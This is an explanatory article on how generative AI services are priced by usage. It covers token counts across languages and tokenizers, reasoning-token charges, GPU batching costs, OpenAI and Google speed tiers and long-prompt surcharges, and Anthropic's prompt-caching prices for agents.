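# Usage-based pricing of generative AI services: how prices per prompt and per token are set across models

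## Tokens, prompts and the cost of serving a model

Under usage-based pricing, customers of generative AI services pay for the amount of work a model does. A generative AI model is a program that produces text, code, images or speech in response to a request, or prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access through apps with a monthly subscription and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send prompts and receive answers. API customers generally pay by use, and some business subscribers now do too. In its token-based ChatGPT Enterprise contracts, for example, OpenAI has replaced a charge per message with a charge for the tokens each message uses.

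The token, a fragment of text that is often part of a word, has become the usual unit of sale. China's National Data Administration put the country's use above 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024, and the three Chinese mobile operators sell monthly token allowances that resemble data bundles. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), which cites these figures, explains that tokens differ from mobile data because a bit is a fixed quantity of information, while the amount of text in a token depends on the model that reads it. The computing needed for each token also varies with the model, the length of the prompt and the number of other requests on the same machine.

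### How text becomes tokens

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on that list. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it may all get different numbers. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word.

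The rule is rough because model families use different vocabularies. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens with one tokenizer and 9 with the one in early Llama models, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). Differences between languages are much larger. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares the same sentences in English and in Indian languages. Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English with the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1.57 times as many with that of GPT-4o and later OpenAI models. At equal prices per token, a Hindi speaker pays more for the same content by the same factor. A larger vocabulary alone does not close the gap. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Nemo both have vocabularies of about 130,000 tokens, yet Hindi needs 2.81 times as many tokens as English on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.79 times as many on Mistral-Nemo.

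A seller can also change the tokenizer from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic warns that the new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. The software developer Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran one long prompt through Anthropic's counting tool and got 5,039 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, or 1.46 times as many. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens, so the charge for reading that prompt rose from 2.5 cents to 3.7 cents. This is only one prompt, and the increase is above the range Anthropic gives, but it shows why price per token is a poor basis for comparing two models, even from the same company.

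### What a request contains and what it costs

Four kinds of token can appear on the bill for a request. Fresh input is the text the model has to read from scratch: the question, any attached documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the formatting tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Cached input is text that the seller has kept in processed form from an earlier request and reuses at a lower price. Reasoning tokens are those the model generates while working towards its answer, usually out of the user's sight. Visible output is the answer itself. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens at the output price, and the bill is then each count times its price, summed:

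bill = fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + (reasoning + visible output) × output price

On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, had GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million fresh input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer sends 2,000 fresh input tokens, and the model generates 1,500 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer. Leaving aside any charge for storing the prompt for reuse, the customer pays

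2,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + (1,500 + 500) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.004 + $0.020 = $0.024.

The answer the customer reads, about 375 words, accounts for half a cent of this. The reasoning accounts for 1.5 cents, more than 60% of the bill.

Reasoning tokens are also the hardest part of the bill for a buyer to predict. Software can count the input before sending it, but that count does not predict how much the model will write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5 and its relatives, gives a usual range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. If the request above had needed 20,000 of them instead of 1,500, it would have cost $0.209, almost nine times as much, for an answer of the same length. The guide's sample usage record lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. Buyers largely have to trust these counts, and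 Aun and colleagues cite research showing that customers find it hard to detect a seller that inflates them.

A buyer can control the number of tokens a model generates in two ways. The effort setting adjusts how much the model reasons before it answers, which changes the number of tokens but not the price per token. The buyer can also cap the output. OpenAI suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and at GPT-6.2 Sol's rate, a cap at that level limits the output charge to 25 cents. A model stops as soon as it reaches the cap, and if it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no visible answer.

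### Prefill and decode

The seller's costs depend on how the machines do the work. Models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A GPU's speed depends on how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it fetches the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) from its memory.

During prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, it can process all the tokens together. The GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to, say, 2,000 tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time and the hardware stays busy. During decode, the stage in which the model writes the answer, each new token depends on the tokens before it. The model therefore produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The GPU has to fetch the weights again on every run, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce tokens.

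Figures from *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) can be used to calculate how much of a GPU's computing capacity is wasted when it serves one user at a time. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used in data centres, is rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second and can read 3.3 terabytes a second from memory. To write one token for one user with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, the GPU reads 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy about a third of one percent of the time, and the user gets about 47 tokens a second.

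This is one reason output costs more than input, five times as much for GPT-6.2 Sol. The ratio is still a commercial decision rather than a measurement. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeServe*, a paper on low-cost serving with idle GPUs, that some platforms charge a single price for input and output for simplicity, although the same technical constraints apply to them.

Long prompts also raise the cost of output. During decode, the model reads a stored record of every earlier token, so generating a token takes more work after a long prompt than after a short one. Aun and colleagues calculate that these reads account for 42% of the total cost of a job with 1,800 input tokens, 30% of them cached, and 420 output tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Bills usually have no separate charge for the reads, so sellers have to recover the cost elsewhere, mostly through the output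 price. The model reads cached tokens too, so a generous discount on cached input shifts even more of the cost onto output.

### From the hourly price of a machine to the cost of a token

Two numbers give the serving cost per token: the price of the machine per hour, and the tokens it produces per second.

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

A machine that costs $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.83. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $8.33. These figures exclude the cost of training the model.

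The formula can also be rearranged to find the speed at which a seller breaks even. Wu and colleagues used the $0.90 per million tokens that the host Together.ai charged for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. At that price, a seller renting eight Nvidia 4090 graphics cards for $5.52 an hour would have to produce about 1,700 tokens a second to cover the rent. A seller renting eight machines with Nvidia L4 chips from Google's cloud for $13.88 an hour would have to produce about 4,300.

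Sellers reach such speeds by batching, or serving many requests in the same step. The GPU fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token of every answer in the batch. Erdil gives a formula for the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the memory read, which is about 300 requests for the 70-billion-weight model above. If nothing else took time, each of the 300 users would still get 47 tokens a second, and the cost per token would fall by a factor of about 300.

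Other things do take time. Each request brings its own record of earlier tokens, and the GPU has to read that too. Aun and colleagues write the memory traffic behind one output token as

W / n + K

where W is the size of the weights, n the number of requests in the batch and K the size of one request's record. A larger batch shrinks W / n and does nothing to K. Meanwhile the whole step moves W + nK bytes, so it lasts longer with every request that joins, and everybody's answer arrives more slowly. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, fitted an equation to the response times of H100 GPUs and of the newer B200. In their fit the time per output token has a fixed part and a part that grows with the batch, and the growth is steeper when prompts are long. Large models also run across many GPUs, and in Erdil's fuller model the traffic between them grows with the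 batch as well.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the tradeoff between speed and cost by running Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU and sending it requests at increasing rates, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The GPU cost $6.98 an hour, Microsoft Azure's on-demand price for half of a two-GPU machine, and Patil assigned the full cost to the output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token | Time per output token, 99th percentile |
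|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s | 7 ms |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s | 12 ms |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s | 38 ms |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s | 71 ms |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 s | 76 ms |

Serving 25 requests a second achieves nearly all of the saving. Past 50, the GPU is full and further requests only queue. Patil also considered a seller who promises that 99% of users see a first token within 0.3 seconds and that later tokens take no more than 50 milliseconds each. The highest tested rate that met this promise was 25 requests a second, at $0.37 per million tokens.

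These costs depend heavily on the rent. At $2 an hour, the $0.31 floor would fall to $0.09. Patil also switched off caching and other common speed-ups, so the figures are high for the hardware. As the top row of the table shows, a company that rents a GPU and sends it one short request a second pays 24 times as much per token as one that keeps the machine full. The larger Mixtral 8x7B, which occupied both GPUs, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at that rate, slightly more than the $15 list price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A seller that pools requests from thousands of customers can keep its batches full, and the price per token partly pays for a share in that pool.

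Erdil's estimates for larger models are theoretical. With H100s at $2 an hour, Erdil estimates that serving DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs $1.10 per million tokens. The estimate is for 54 GPUs handling 247 requests at once, with each user receiving 116 tokens a second. The hourly formula gives a similar figure of $1.05, since the 54 GPUs cost $108 an hour and produce about 28,700 tokens a second (247 × 116).

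Erdil assumes that the weights take one byte each, that demand is always enough to fill the batch, and that the GPUs sustain 70% of their rated arithmetic speed and 75% of their rated memory speed. A small model drafts tokens for the large one to check (speculative decoding), with 80% of the drafts accepted. To account for how fast a service buyers want, Erdil also assumes that the value of a token grows with a high power of its speed, about the third power in the text and the fourth in the results. A seller whose customers do not mind waiting could go below $1.10.

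The same method gives a cost of $0.27 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and $4.53 for GPT-4, though the GPT-4 figure relies on an outside report of how OpenAI built the model. Chips newer than the H100 have since come into use. Erdil finds that speed at a given cost rose by about 25% between earlier Nvidia generations. Erdil also found that hosts charged less than twice the GPU rent, based on 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models. Outsiders cannot repeat that check on a closed model without knowing how many weights it has.

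### What a seller can count, and who carries the risk

Because of batching, the cost of a request depends on which other requests are served at the same time. Aun and colleagues prove from this that no meter can have all three properties that buyers and sellers would both like: the charges for single requests add up to the total, a request's charge does not depend on other people's traffic, and the total always matches the cost. Suppose n identical requests produce T tokens each. Served together, they move T(W + nK) bytes. Served one after another, they move nT(W + K) bytes, which is more. A meter with the first two properties charges the same total in both cases, so the total fails to match the cost in at least one of them.

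Every tariff therefore involves a trade-off. With a fixed price per token, the bill depends only on the customer's own use, but the seller bears the loss when batches run half empty. If the seller divides its actual costs among customers afterwards, each customer's bill also depends on other customers' use. Reserved capacity, where the buyer pays for machine time whether or not they use it, puts the whole risk of idle hardware on the buyer. In a simulation that Aun and colleagues calibrated on three GPUs, flat token counting mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36.

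Idle hardware is one risk, and an unexpectedly long request is another. The unit of sale determines who pays for the extra length. In *Consumption Pricing Units in AI*, Rickard lists most of the units below and says a good unit should be easy to measure and understand, be relevant to what the service does, and encourage efficient use.

| Unit | Example | Who pays when a request runs long |
|---|---|---|
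| Token | GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 per million | The buyer, for every extra token |
| Word or character | A writing tool that charges for finished text | The buyer for a longer text, the seller for hidden reasoning |
| Prompt or API call | One fee per message | The seller |
| Minute | OpenAI's GPT-Live voice service at $0.05 per active minute | The buyer for the time, the seller for the work done within it |
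| Image | One fee per picture | The seller, if larger pictures cost the same |
| Machine time or reserved capacity | A rented GPU | The buyer, who also pays for idle hours |
| Success | A fee only for code that passes a test | The seller, who also pays for failed attempts |
| Credit | A balance on a platform | Whoever would pay under the unit the credit stands for |

A platform that bought GPT-6.2 Sol at list price and resold it for a flat 3 cents a prompt would earn 0.6 cents on the request worked out above, which cost 2.4 cents. On the version with 20,000 reasoning tokens it would lose 17.9 cents, and it would need about 30 ordinary requests to recover the loss. The mix of requests would also change, because people with long jobs have the most to gain from a flat fee. Rickard notes that a seller who charges per call needs some protection against attracting them. Poe, Cursor and GitHub Copilot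 all had to deal with this problem when they charged by the prompt. Charging by the token shifts the risk to the buyer, who learns the cost of a request only after it has run.

Many prices combine units in ways that limit the seller's risk. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the model's normal token rate for the text retrieved. With an older version of the search tool on its non-reasoning models, it charged $25 per 1,000 searches and nothing for the text. The extra $15 is roughly a fee for bearing the risk of long results. At $2 per million input tokens, it would pay for 7,500 tokens per search, close to the fixed 8,000 tokens per search that OpenAI bills on two of its small models.

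In ChatGPT Enterprise contracts, OpenAI charges $0.05 for each connected minute of voice and bills the model behind the voice separately by the token, so a problem that takes more reasoning costs more. OpenAI mostly charges for images by the token rather than by the picture. The standard rate for its gpt-image-2.6 models is $30 per million output image tokens, and larger or more detailed pictures use more tokens.

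Charging by success favours the buyer most, but it needs a test that both sides accept. Rickard's examples, modelled on payment per conversion in advertising, are code that compiles or passes a test. Few chatbot requests have an outcome that is so easy to check. Credits can stand for any of the other units, but they add uncertainty because the platform sets how many credits each model uses, and buyers who already hold credits have no say when that rate changes.

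## How OpenAI and Google sell one model at several prices

In November 2026, OpenAI's list price for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from $20 to $120, depending on how soon the customer wanted them. Google also sells its Gemini models at several speeds. Both companies charge more for more capable models, and for some models the price also varies with the length of the prompt, the region where the model runs or the date.

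### The models, from Astra to Luna

OpenAI sells its main models under four names. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is for the hardest projects and Sol is for everyday work. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, adds Terra, for reading images, operating software and writing, and Luna, for large numbers of simple tasks. The last column below shows the cost of the request from the previous section, with 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

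| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 9.6 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | 1.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.12 cents |

The Astra and Sol rates come from the November list. That list prices Terra and Luna only in a half-price tier, so the table shows double those rates. The doubled Luna rate matches the standard rate on OpenAI's list of 27 September.

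Astra costs 4 times as much per token as Sol and 80 times as much as Luna. Neighbouring models can differ much less in ability than in price. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to GPT-6 Astra in performance, at a fifth of the price per token. The extra money a buyer spends on Astra mostly buys success on the jobs where Sol fails. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations while writing far fewer output tokens, so the price per token overstates the difference in cost per job. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra would be cheaper than Sol on the same job only if it used less than a quarter as many tokens.

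Output costs five times as much as input for all four models, but that ratio has changed over the years. OpenAI's *Pricing*, a longer list from September 2026 that includes older models, lists output at 2 times the price of input for the original GPT-4, 4 times for GPT-4o, 8 times for GPT-5 and 6 times for GPT-5.5. Changes this large, in both directions, further suggest that the ratio is mostly a commercial decision.

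OpenAI also sells versions of its models for particular professions. GPT-6.2 Astra for legal work costs the same as ordinary Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use, costs $20 and $100, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra.

### What speed costs

Having chosen a model, the customer chooses a service tier. These were the tiers for GPT-6.2 Astra on 21 November 2026, from cheapest to dearest:

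| Tier | Multiple of standard | Input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 4.8 cents |
| Background, answer within 8 hours | 0.6 | $4.80 | $24.00 | 5.8 cents |
| Background, answer within 2 hours | 0.7 | $5.60 | $28.00 | 6.7 cents |
| Standard | 1 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 9.6 cents |
| Fast | 2 | $16.00 | $80.00 | 19.2 cents |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | 3 | $24.00 | $120.00 | 28.8 cents |
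| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 6 | $48.00 | $240.00 | 57.6 cents |

The same multiples apply to GPT-6.2 Sol. The price of cached input also changes with the tier, so a batch customer pays half as much for it.

Ultrafast already costs six times the standard rate on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the triple rate on GPT-6.2 is an introductory price. From March, Ultrafast customers will pay 12 times as much per token as batch customers.

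The markup for fast mode, which was called priority processing until 30 July 2026, used to vary by model. OpenAI charged 1.7 times the standard rate for GPT-4o, twice the rate for GPT-5 and 2.5 times the rate for GPT-5.5. It has charged double for GPT-5.6 and every model since. Fast mode does not always include a contractual guarantee of response time, and OpenAI offers none for GPT-6 Astra.

Google's price range is narrower. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed batch and "flex" requests at half the standard rate and priority requests at 1.8 times that rate on 30 November 2026. Google Cloud also sells reserved capacity by the unit, at a rate that falls as the commitment gets longer. The one-year rate is 62% lower than the one-week rate.

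On the price list that Google published for individual developers in August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash was free up to a usage limit, but Google could use the prompts and answers to improve its products. Paying customers got higher limits, and Google did not use their content for this purpose.

Processing location adds a smaller amount to the price. OpenAI charges 10% more to process requests in a chosen region, for models released since 5 March 2026. Google Cloud charges 10% more to use most of its recent Gemini models outside its worldwide pool of machines. The seller can send a request in the worldwide pool wherever there is room, but not when a customer requires one region.

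### Why a seller discounts delay

A seller has to rent enough GPUs for the busiest hours, and pays for them in the quiet hours too. Suppose the rent is $2,400 a day for machines that can generate 2.4 billion tokens a day, and the seller charges $2 per million. Customers who want answers at once use 60% of the day's capacity. They pay $2,880, which leaves $480 after rent. The other 960 million tokens of capacity go unused, mostly at night. If the seller offers them at $1 per million to people who can wait, and sells them all, revenue rises by $960 and the amount left after rent triples to $1,440. The extra work adds little cost beyond electricity.

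This assumes that new customers buy the cheap tokens. When an existing customer moves from the $2 service to the $1 service, the seller loses $1 per million tokens, as much as it gains from a new customer. The discount therefore raises revenue only if new customers buy more of the cheap tokens than existing customers do. But existing customers who switch also move their work out of the busy hours, so the seller can rent fewer machines.

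OpenAI's older discount, Flex, is the most direct example of using spare capacity. Customers pay batch rates for slower answers, and OpenAI may refuse a request if it lacks capacity, but doesn't charge for it. In that case, OpenAI's *Flex processing* suggests trying again later. The guide recommends Flex for testing models, adding information to datasets and other work where nobody is waiting for the result.

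The guide also suggests resending refused requests at the standard rate. If Flex refused one request in five, a customer who did this would pay 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of the standard price on average, and every request would get through. That is the same 40% discount that OpenAI now gives for an eight-hour wait. OpenAI is phasing out Flex and has not added it to GPT-6.2. The background tiers, which opened on 17 November, give a smaller discount than Flex but have a time limit that customers can plan around.

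Most of OpenAI's discount for background requests comes from the first two hours of waiting. On GPT-6.2 Astra, customers save $12 per million output tokens if they agree to wait two hours, and another $4 if they agree to wait eight. A two-hour delay is probably enough to avoid a short surge in demand, while an eight-hour delay can move a request from the afternoon into the night. The discount depends on how long the customer agrees to wait and is the same at any hour of the day.

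The tiers also sort customers by urgency. OpenAI cannot tell from a prompt whether someone is waiting for the answer, but it can let customers choose a tier. A company whose chatbot talks to shoppers cannot use a service that may answer in two hours, so it pays the standard rate or more. A company that wants to label ten years of old invoices can wait, so it will take the discount. The delay helps separate the two groups, because a half-price service that answered just as quickly would attract urgent customers too. Economists have formal models of such menus.

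It is harder to say how much of the fast price reflects cost. In Patil's measurements on a small model, cutting the load on a GPU from 25 requests a second to 10 slightly more than doubled the cost per token, which is close to OpenAI's markup for fast mode. But OpenAI may use different chips or methods for its fast tiers. Its markup also went from 1.7 times to 2.5 and then down to 2 across models, so it was probably based partly on what urgent customers would pay.

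Large volumes go through the batch service. OpenAI's biggest API customers can have 15 billion tokens waiting in the batch queue, according to the developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, while their limit for ordinary requests is 40 million tokens a minute. Sending the same work through the ordinary service at that limit would take more than six hours.

### The surcharge on long prompts

GPT-6 Astra can take in about a million tokens at once, but OpenAI charges more when a prompt has over 272,000 input tokens. It doubles the price of input and cached input and charges 1.5 times as much for output. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens.

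Take a request with 2,000 output tokens and no caching. With exactly 272,000 input tokens, it costs

272,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $2.72 + $0.10 = $2.82.

With one more input token, it costs

272,001 × $20 / 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $75 / 1,000,000 = $5.44 + $0.15 = $5.59.

The extra token costs $2.77. An income tax with brackets avoids such jumps by applying the higher rate only to income above the threshold. If OpenAI did the same, it would charge $3.28 to read a prompt of 300,000 tokens instead of $6.00.

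Long prompts cost more to serve, but that cost rises gradually with length. The doubling of the price at 272,000 tokens is a billing rule, not a result of the hardware, and buyers can work around it. If a job doesn't need the whole text in view at once, splitting a 300,000-token prompt into two prompts of 150,000 cuts the price of reading it from $6.00 to $3.00.

The surcharge for long prompts multiplies the price of each service tier. In September, a request over the length threshold cost $40 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens in fast mode, and $10 and $37.50 in batch. OpenAI applied the same multiples to the larger models from GPT-5.4 onwards. GPT-5.2 and earlier models, and the small GPT-5.4 models, had the same price at every prompt length.

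GPT-6.2 Astra appears to keep the surcharge. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a British software directory, lists the same 272,000-token threshold and the same multiples, again applied to the whole request. OpenAI's own November price list no longer has long-prompt columns for any model, including GPT-6 Astra, so it does not settle the question. But OpenAI's pricing notes for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office work and programming, still list long context as a possible extra charge, except for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account.

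By TrustList's figures, the request above would cost $2.26 on GPT-6.2 Astra with a prompt at the threshold and $4.47 with a prompt just over it. The longest prompt the model accepts, 922,000 tokens, is more than three times the threshold and would cost $14.75 to read.

### What OpenAI does not bill by the token

Some of what a model uses has little to do with tokens. When a model runs code, for example, it does so in a container, a small separate computer that OpenAI sets up for the job, and OpenAI charges for the container's memory and time. The main charges of this kind in November 2026 were:

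| Service | Unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1,000 searches | $10, plus the tokens the model reads |
| Search in the customer's files | 1,000 searches | $2.50 |
| File storage | Gigabyte per day | $0.10, first gigabyte free |
| Container for running code | 20-minute session | $0.03 for 1 GB of memory, up to $1.92 for 64 GB |
| Live voice (GPT-Live) | Minute, counted by the second | $0.05 active, $0.02 on standby |
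| Live transcription | Minute | $0.017 |
| Live translation | Minute | $0.034 |

The September list also included video from the Sora 2 models at $0.10 to $0.70 a second, depending on the model and picture size. Speech from two older models cost $15 and $30 per million characters.

These tool charges are the same for every model, so they make up a larger share of the bill on cheaper models. Suppose a model makes 40 web searches, uses a 4 GB container for 20 minutes, reads 100,000 tokens of fresh input and writes 20,000 tokens. The searches cost $0.40 and the container $0.12. The tokens cost $1.60 on GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 on Sol and $0.02 on Luna. Tool charges are therefore a quarter of the bill with Astra, more than half with Sol and 96% with Luna. Accepting slower background processing does not reduce tool charges much, because OpenAI's discount for it covers only the model's token rates.

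With Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 searches after the first 5,000 each month, and nothing for the text that the model reads as a result. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches but also bills for that text. At $2 per million input tokens, OpenAI is cheaper if searches return fewer than 2,000 tokens each on average, and Google is cheaper if they return more.

Google has also changed how it charges for search. With Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud charges $35 per 1,000 prompts that use search, however many searches the model makes for each. With the newer models, it charges for every search, so the customer rather than Google now pays for extra searches. A prompt that needs one or two searches costs less under the new rule, and one that needs three or more costs more.

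### Google's move from characters to tokens

For Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Google Cloud used to charge for text per 1,000 characters of input and output, not counting spaces, instead of per token. It charged for images individually and for audio and video by the second. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $0.0003125 per 1,000 characters of input and $0.00125 per 1,000 characters of output. Google Cloud estimates that a token is about four characters, so these prices correspond to about $1.25 and $5 per million tokens.

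A character price has some advantages for buyers. Anyone can count characters without the model's tokenizer, and a new tokenizer cannot raise the bill. Speakers of languages that tokenizers cut into many small pieces also benefit. A Hindi prompt cost as much as an English prompt with the same number of characters, and Google absorbed any difference in the number of tokens. Programmers did not pay for the spaces that indent their code.

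Google Cloud switched from character to token pricing with Gemini 2.0. It kept a table of equivalent character prices, but the bill depends only on tokens. All input is now counted in tokens. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels counts as 1,290 tokens, a second of video as 258 and a second of audio as 25. Tokens also made it possible to charge for reasoning that the user does not see, and from Gemini 2.5 on, the output price covers both that reasoning and the answer. A few services are still priced by the character, such as Google Cloud's translation service, which costs $10 per million characters read and $10 per million written.

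Token billing can make a conversation cost more per minute as it gets longer. Google's Live API, for spoken conversations, charges at every turn for all the tokens in the session so far, up to a limit that the customer can set. Gemini 3.8 Live costs $3 per million audio input tokens and $12 per million audio output tokens. If the user and the model take turns speaking for ten seconds each, every exchange adds 500 tokens. If earlier speech counts as audio input, 20 exchanges cost $0.36, or about 5 cents a minute. After 40 exchanges the total is $1.32, almost 10 cents a minute, because the customer has paid for the first exchange again on each of the 39 later turns.

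GPT-Live costs 5 cents a minute however long the conversation lasts, or $0.67 for the 40 exchanges, though OpenAI charges separately for the model that works behind the voice. OpenAI therefore absorbs the added cost of processing a longer conversation, while Google passes it on to customers.

### Google's prices by prompt length and by date

Google charges more for long prompts, much as OpenAI does. Gemini 1.5 cost twice as much when the prompt had more than 128,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, a customer whose prompt has more than 200,000 tokens pays double for input and 1.5 times as much for output, and these higher rates apply to the whole request.

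Gemini 4 has one price for every length. Google Cloud's table for the Gemini 4 models has no column for long prompts, although a general note about higher long-prompt rates still stands further down the same page. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that makes tools for developers, also describes Gemini 4 Argon as having flat pricing at any length. These are Google Cloud's standard rates, per million tokens of input and output:

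| Model | 30 November 2026 | Next scheduled price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 from 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | $4 / $20 from 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | None |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 from 1 January 2027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 200,000 input tokens | $2 / $12 | None |
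| Gemini 3.1 Pro, above 200,000 input tokens | $4 / $18 | None |

Google Cloud's page confirms that, the day before the increase was due, Google still planned to raise the prices of Carbon and Argon. On 29 November, Google's separate price list for developers showed the same date and prices, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese log of official price changes. The increase applies to the other tiers too. Carbon's batch prices were due to double, from $1 to $2 and from $5 to $10, so batch customers would pay in December what standard customers paid in November.

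Carbon charges $4 per million input tokens for every prompt, which is what Gemini 3.1 Pro charges only for long ones. Dropping the surcharge therefore helps people with long documents more than people with short questions. Reading 300,000 tokens costs $1.20 on either model, while reading 100,000 costs $0.40 on Carbon and $0.20 on 3.1 Pro. Carbon is newer and stronger, so this comparison is a poor guide to value for money, but a buyer who switches from 3.1 Pro to Carbon will pay twice as much for input on short prompts.

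Google Cloud gives the launch discount as credits worth 50% of what the customer spends on the model. Carbon's standard price was in effect $4 and $20 from the start, with half returned as credits until the end of November. Customers using the "Cyber Permissive" versions of Carbon and Argon got no discount and paid $4 and $20 throughout.

The discount also changed how the models ranked by price. Until 30 November, Carbon and Argon cost a third less than Neon and the same as GPT-6.2 Sol. At the new price, they cost a third more than Neon, twice as much as Sol and half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company built a product on Carbon in November and used 500 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month, its monthly bill would rise from $2,000 to $4,000 for the same usage.

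Google announced in advance when its temporary prices would end, so buyers could plan for the change. All of these prices double when they expire. Even after doubling, Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash will cost $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output from January, compared with $1.50 and $9 for their predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed. Since 13 November 2026, however, a customer whose Gemini 4 answer runs past 32,000 tokens pays for the tokens that can still be retrieved, even if the connection times out before the request finishes. Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $20 at Carbon's December price.

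Sellers sometimes cancel or delay price increases they have announced. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and planned to raise it to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026, but on 10 August it made the launch price permanent, according to oaoage. OpenAI said in September that its promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol would last at least until 21 November, and later moved the end date to 30 November.

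## How Anthropic prices reused text

Anthropic charges three kinds of price for input to its Claude models. New text costs the ordinary input price, storing text that the model has just processed (a cache write) costs more, and reusing the stored text (a cache read) costs much less. The read price matters most to people who run agents, programs in which a model works through a long task in many steps, because an agent repeatedly sends the same text to the model.

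### Why an agent's input grows with the square of its steps

A model retains nothing between requests. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fixes a bug, the software sends the result of each step, such as reading a file or running a test, to the model in a new API request. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains, each request has to contain the instructions, the project notes, every earlier message and tool result, and then the new material at the end.

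If every step adds d tokens, step k sends k × d tokens, and n steps send

d × (1 + 2 + … + n) = d × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a step sends 2,000 tokens in the first step and 200,000 in the hundredth. Over the 100 steps it sends 10.1 million tokens, although only 200,000 of them are new. At the $4 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, the input costs $40.40. A run of 200 steps would cost $160.80, about four times as much.

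### What the cache stores

The cache stores the record a model makes while reading a prompt, so that the model does not have to read the same text again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds these records in memory with a hash, a short code computed from the text, and does not store the text itself. When a new request arrives, the system computes the hash of its opening part and looks for a match.

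The match has to be exact from the first token onwards, because the record of each token depends on all the tokens before it. An agent meets this condition easily, since it only adds text at the end. Other software can miss it by accident. For example, if the stored part of a long prompt ends with a line that contains the current time, the customer pays for a new write on every request and never gets a read, which costs 25% more than not caching.

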